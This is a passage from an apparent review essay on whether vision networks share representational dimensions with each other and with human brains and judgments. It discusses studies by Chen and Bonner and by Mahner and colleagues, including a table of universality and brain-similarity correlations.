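If this is right, replacing narrow labels with broad ones should improve agreement with people, and Mehta and Bonner found that eight broad classes were enough to improve it. Much of the problem should also lie in how strongly a network represents each distinction, which fits the finding that a linear transformation recovers a good deal of human similarity structure from some networks.

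But narrowness alone cannot be the cause. ImageNet-21K has many more categories than standard ImageNet's 1,000, and several networks trained on it agreed with people better after probing. More categories also helped in Mehta and Bonner's experiments with WordNet labels. A better version of the theory is that labels harm alignment when they don't encode how categories relate to each other. An experiment could test this by keeping the 1,000 categories but penalising a network less for confusing similar ones. If that didn't improve agreement with people, this version would probably be wrong too.

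### Shared dimensions and idiosyncratic ones

Both kinds of theory treat a network's representation as a whole that becomes more or less humanlike. Chen and Bonner instead asked which parts of it other networks share. They divided the activity in each network's layers into principal components and tried to predict each component from other networks. A component's universality is the median correlation between its predicted and actual values. Its brain similarity is the average correlation when the predictors are fMRI responses from eight people viewing the same 872 images.

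They did this for four sets of networks.

| Set of networks | Components | Correlation between universality and brain similarity | After controlling for component rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ResNet-18s with different random seeds | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 architectures trained on ImageNet | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 ResNet-50s trained on different tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained ResNet-18s | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

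Most components were idiosyncratic and unlike anything in the brain data, but a small group were both universal and brainlike. Components that account for more of a network's activity tend to be more universal and more brainlike, which explains much, but not all, of the relationship between the two measures.

The untrained networks have the highest correlation but the least brainlike shared components. Random filters respond to some of the same simple patterns, such as gradual changes in brightness, but training adds something these patterns lack. In a late layer of the trained ResNet-50s, the 100 most universal components grouped images by meaning, and the similarities between images on these components correlated at 0.37 with the similarities between their captions. For the 100 least universal components, the correlation was zero.

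Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, extended this to 162 networks and 22,248 photographs of objects. They computed the similarity of every pair of photographs in each network's next-to-last layer, then looked for 50 dimensions that would reproduce the table of similarities:

S ≈ WWᵀ

S is the table, and W gives each photograph a score of zero or more on each dimension. Photographs of food might score high on one dimension, and photographs of red objects on another. The researchers paired each dimension with its best counterpart in every other network, without using any counterpart twice. A dimension's universality is the average of how well its pairs matched, corrected for chance. Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Dimensions from repeated runs on the same network matched at about 0.84, so even the most universal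 dimensions were far from identical across networks.

Online participants then looked at the highest-scoring photographs for 1,059 of the dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones, which mostly grouped objects by meaning.

Networks with higher average universality also tended to be better at predicting activity in macaque IT (correlation 0.74) and people's odd-one-out choices (correlation 0.76). Within networks, the more universal half of the dimensions matched 42% of human choices and the less universal half matched 37%, compared with 33% by chance. Eight of nine networks became more universal after training on humanlike similarity judgments.

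Scale, however, did not seem to produce universality, whose correlations with ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) and number of parameters (0.08) were not significant. This seems to conflict with the platonic hypothesis, which predicts that larger and more capable networks should have more in common. Huh and colleagues could reply that they measured ability on many tasks, whereas ImageNet accuracy covers only one. Training objectives had some effect. Among ResNet-50s trained on one task each, those that classified objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, but several of their comparisons involve only nine to twelve networks and could easily miss a moderate effect.

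The shared dimensions could explain why accurate networks are only partly humanlike. Mahner and colleagues found that idiosyncratic dimensions contribute as much to a network's similarities as universal ones do. A network could therefore contain the dimensions people use and still give different answers from people, because it weights other dimensions equally. Greater accuracy would not make the network more humanlike if it left this balance unchanged.

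Chen and Bonner's data contain one direct test of this view. If some components were strongly brainlike but appeared in only a few networks, alignment would depend more on particular designs than on what networks share. Chen and Bonner found very few such components. Finding many in a more varied collection of networks would count against the theory, as would finding a diverse set of well-trained networks whose shared dimensions did not resemble the brain. Chen and Bonner note that networks can share a feature without becoming brainlike, as they would if all were trained to count red pixels. Their networks, like those of Mahner and colleagues, came from a research community that trains mostly on photographs people chose to take, so some of the agreement may reflect that community's habits rather than a general law of vision.

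Even if the dimensions that networks share can be predicted from brain activity, networks may not contain everything the brain represents. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) identifies the dimensions of a person's fMRI responses that recur reliably when the same images are repeated, then compares how well vision networks and other people's brains recover each one. It shows that a network can predict brain activity accurately overall and still recover different dimensions than other people's brains do.
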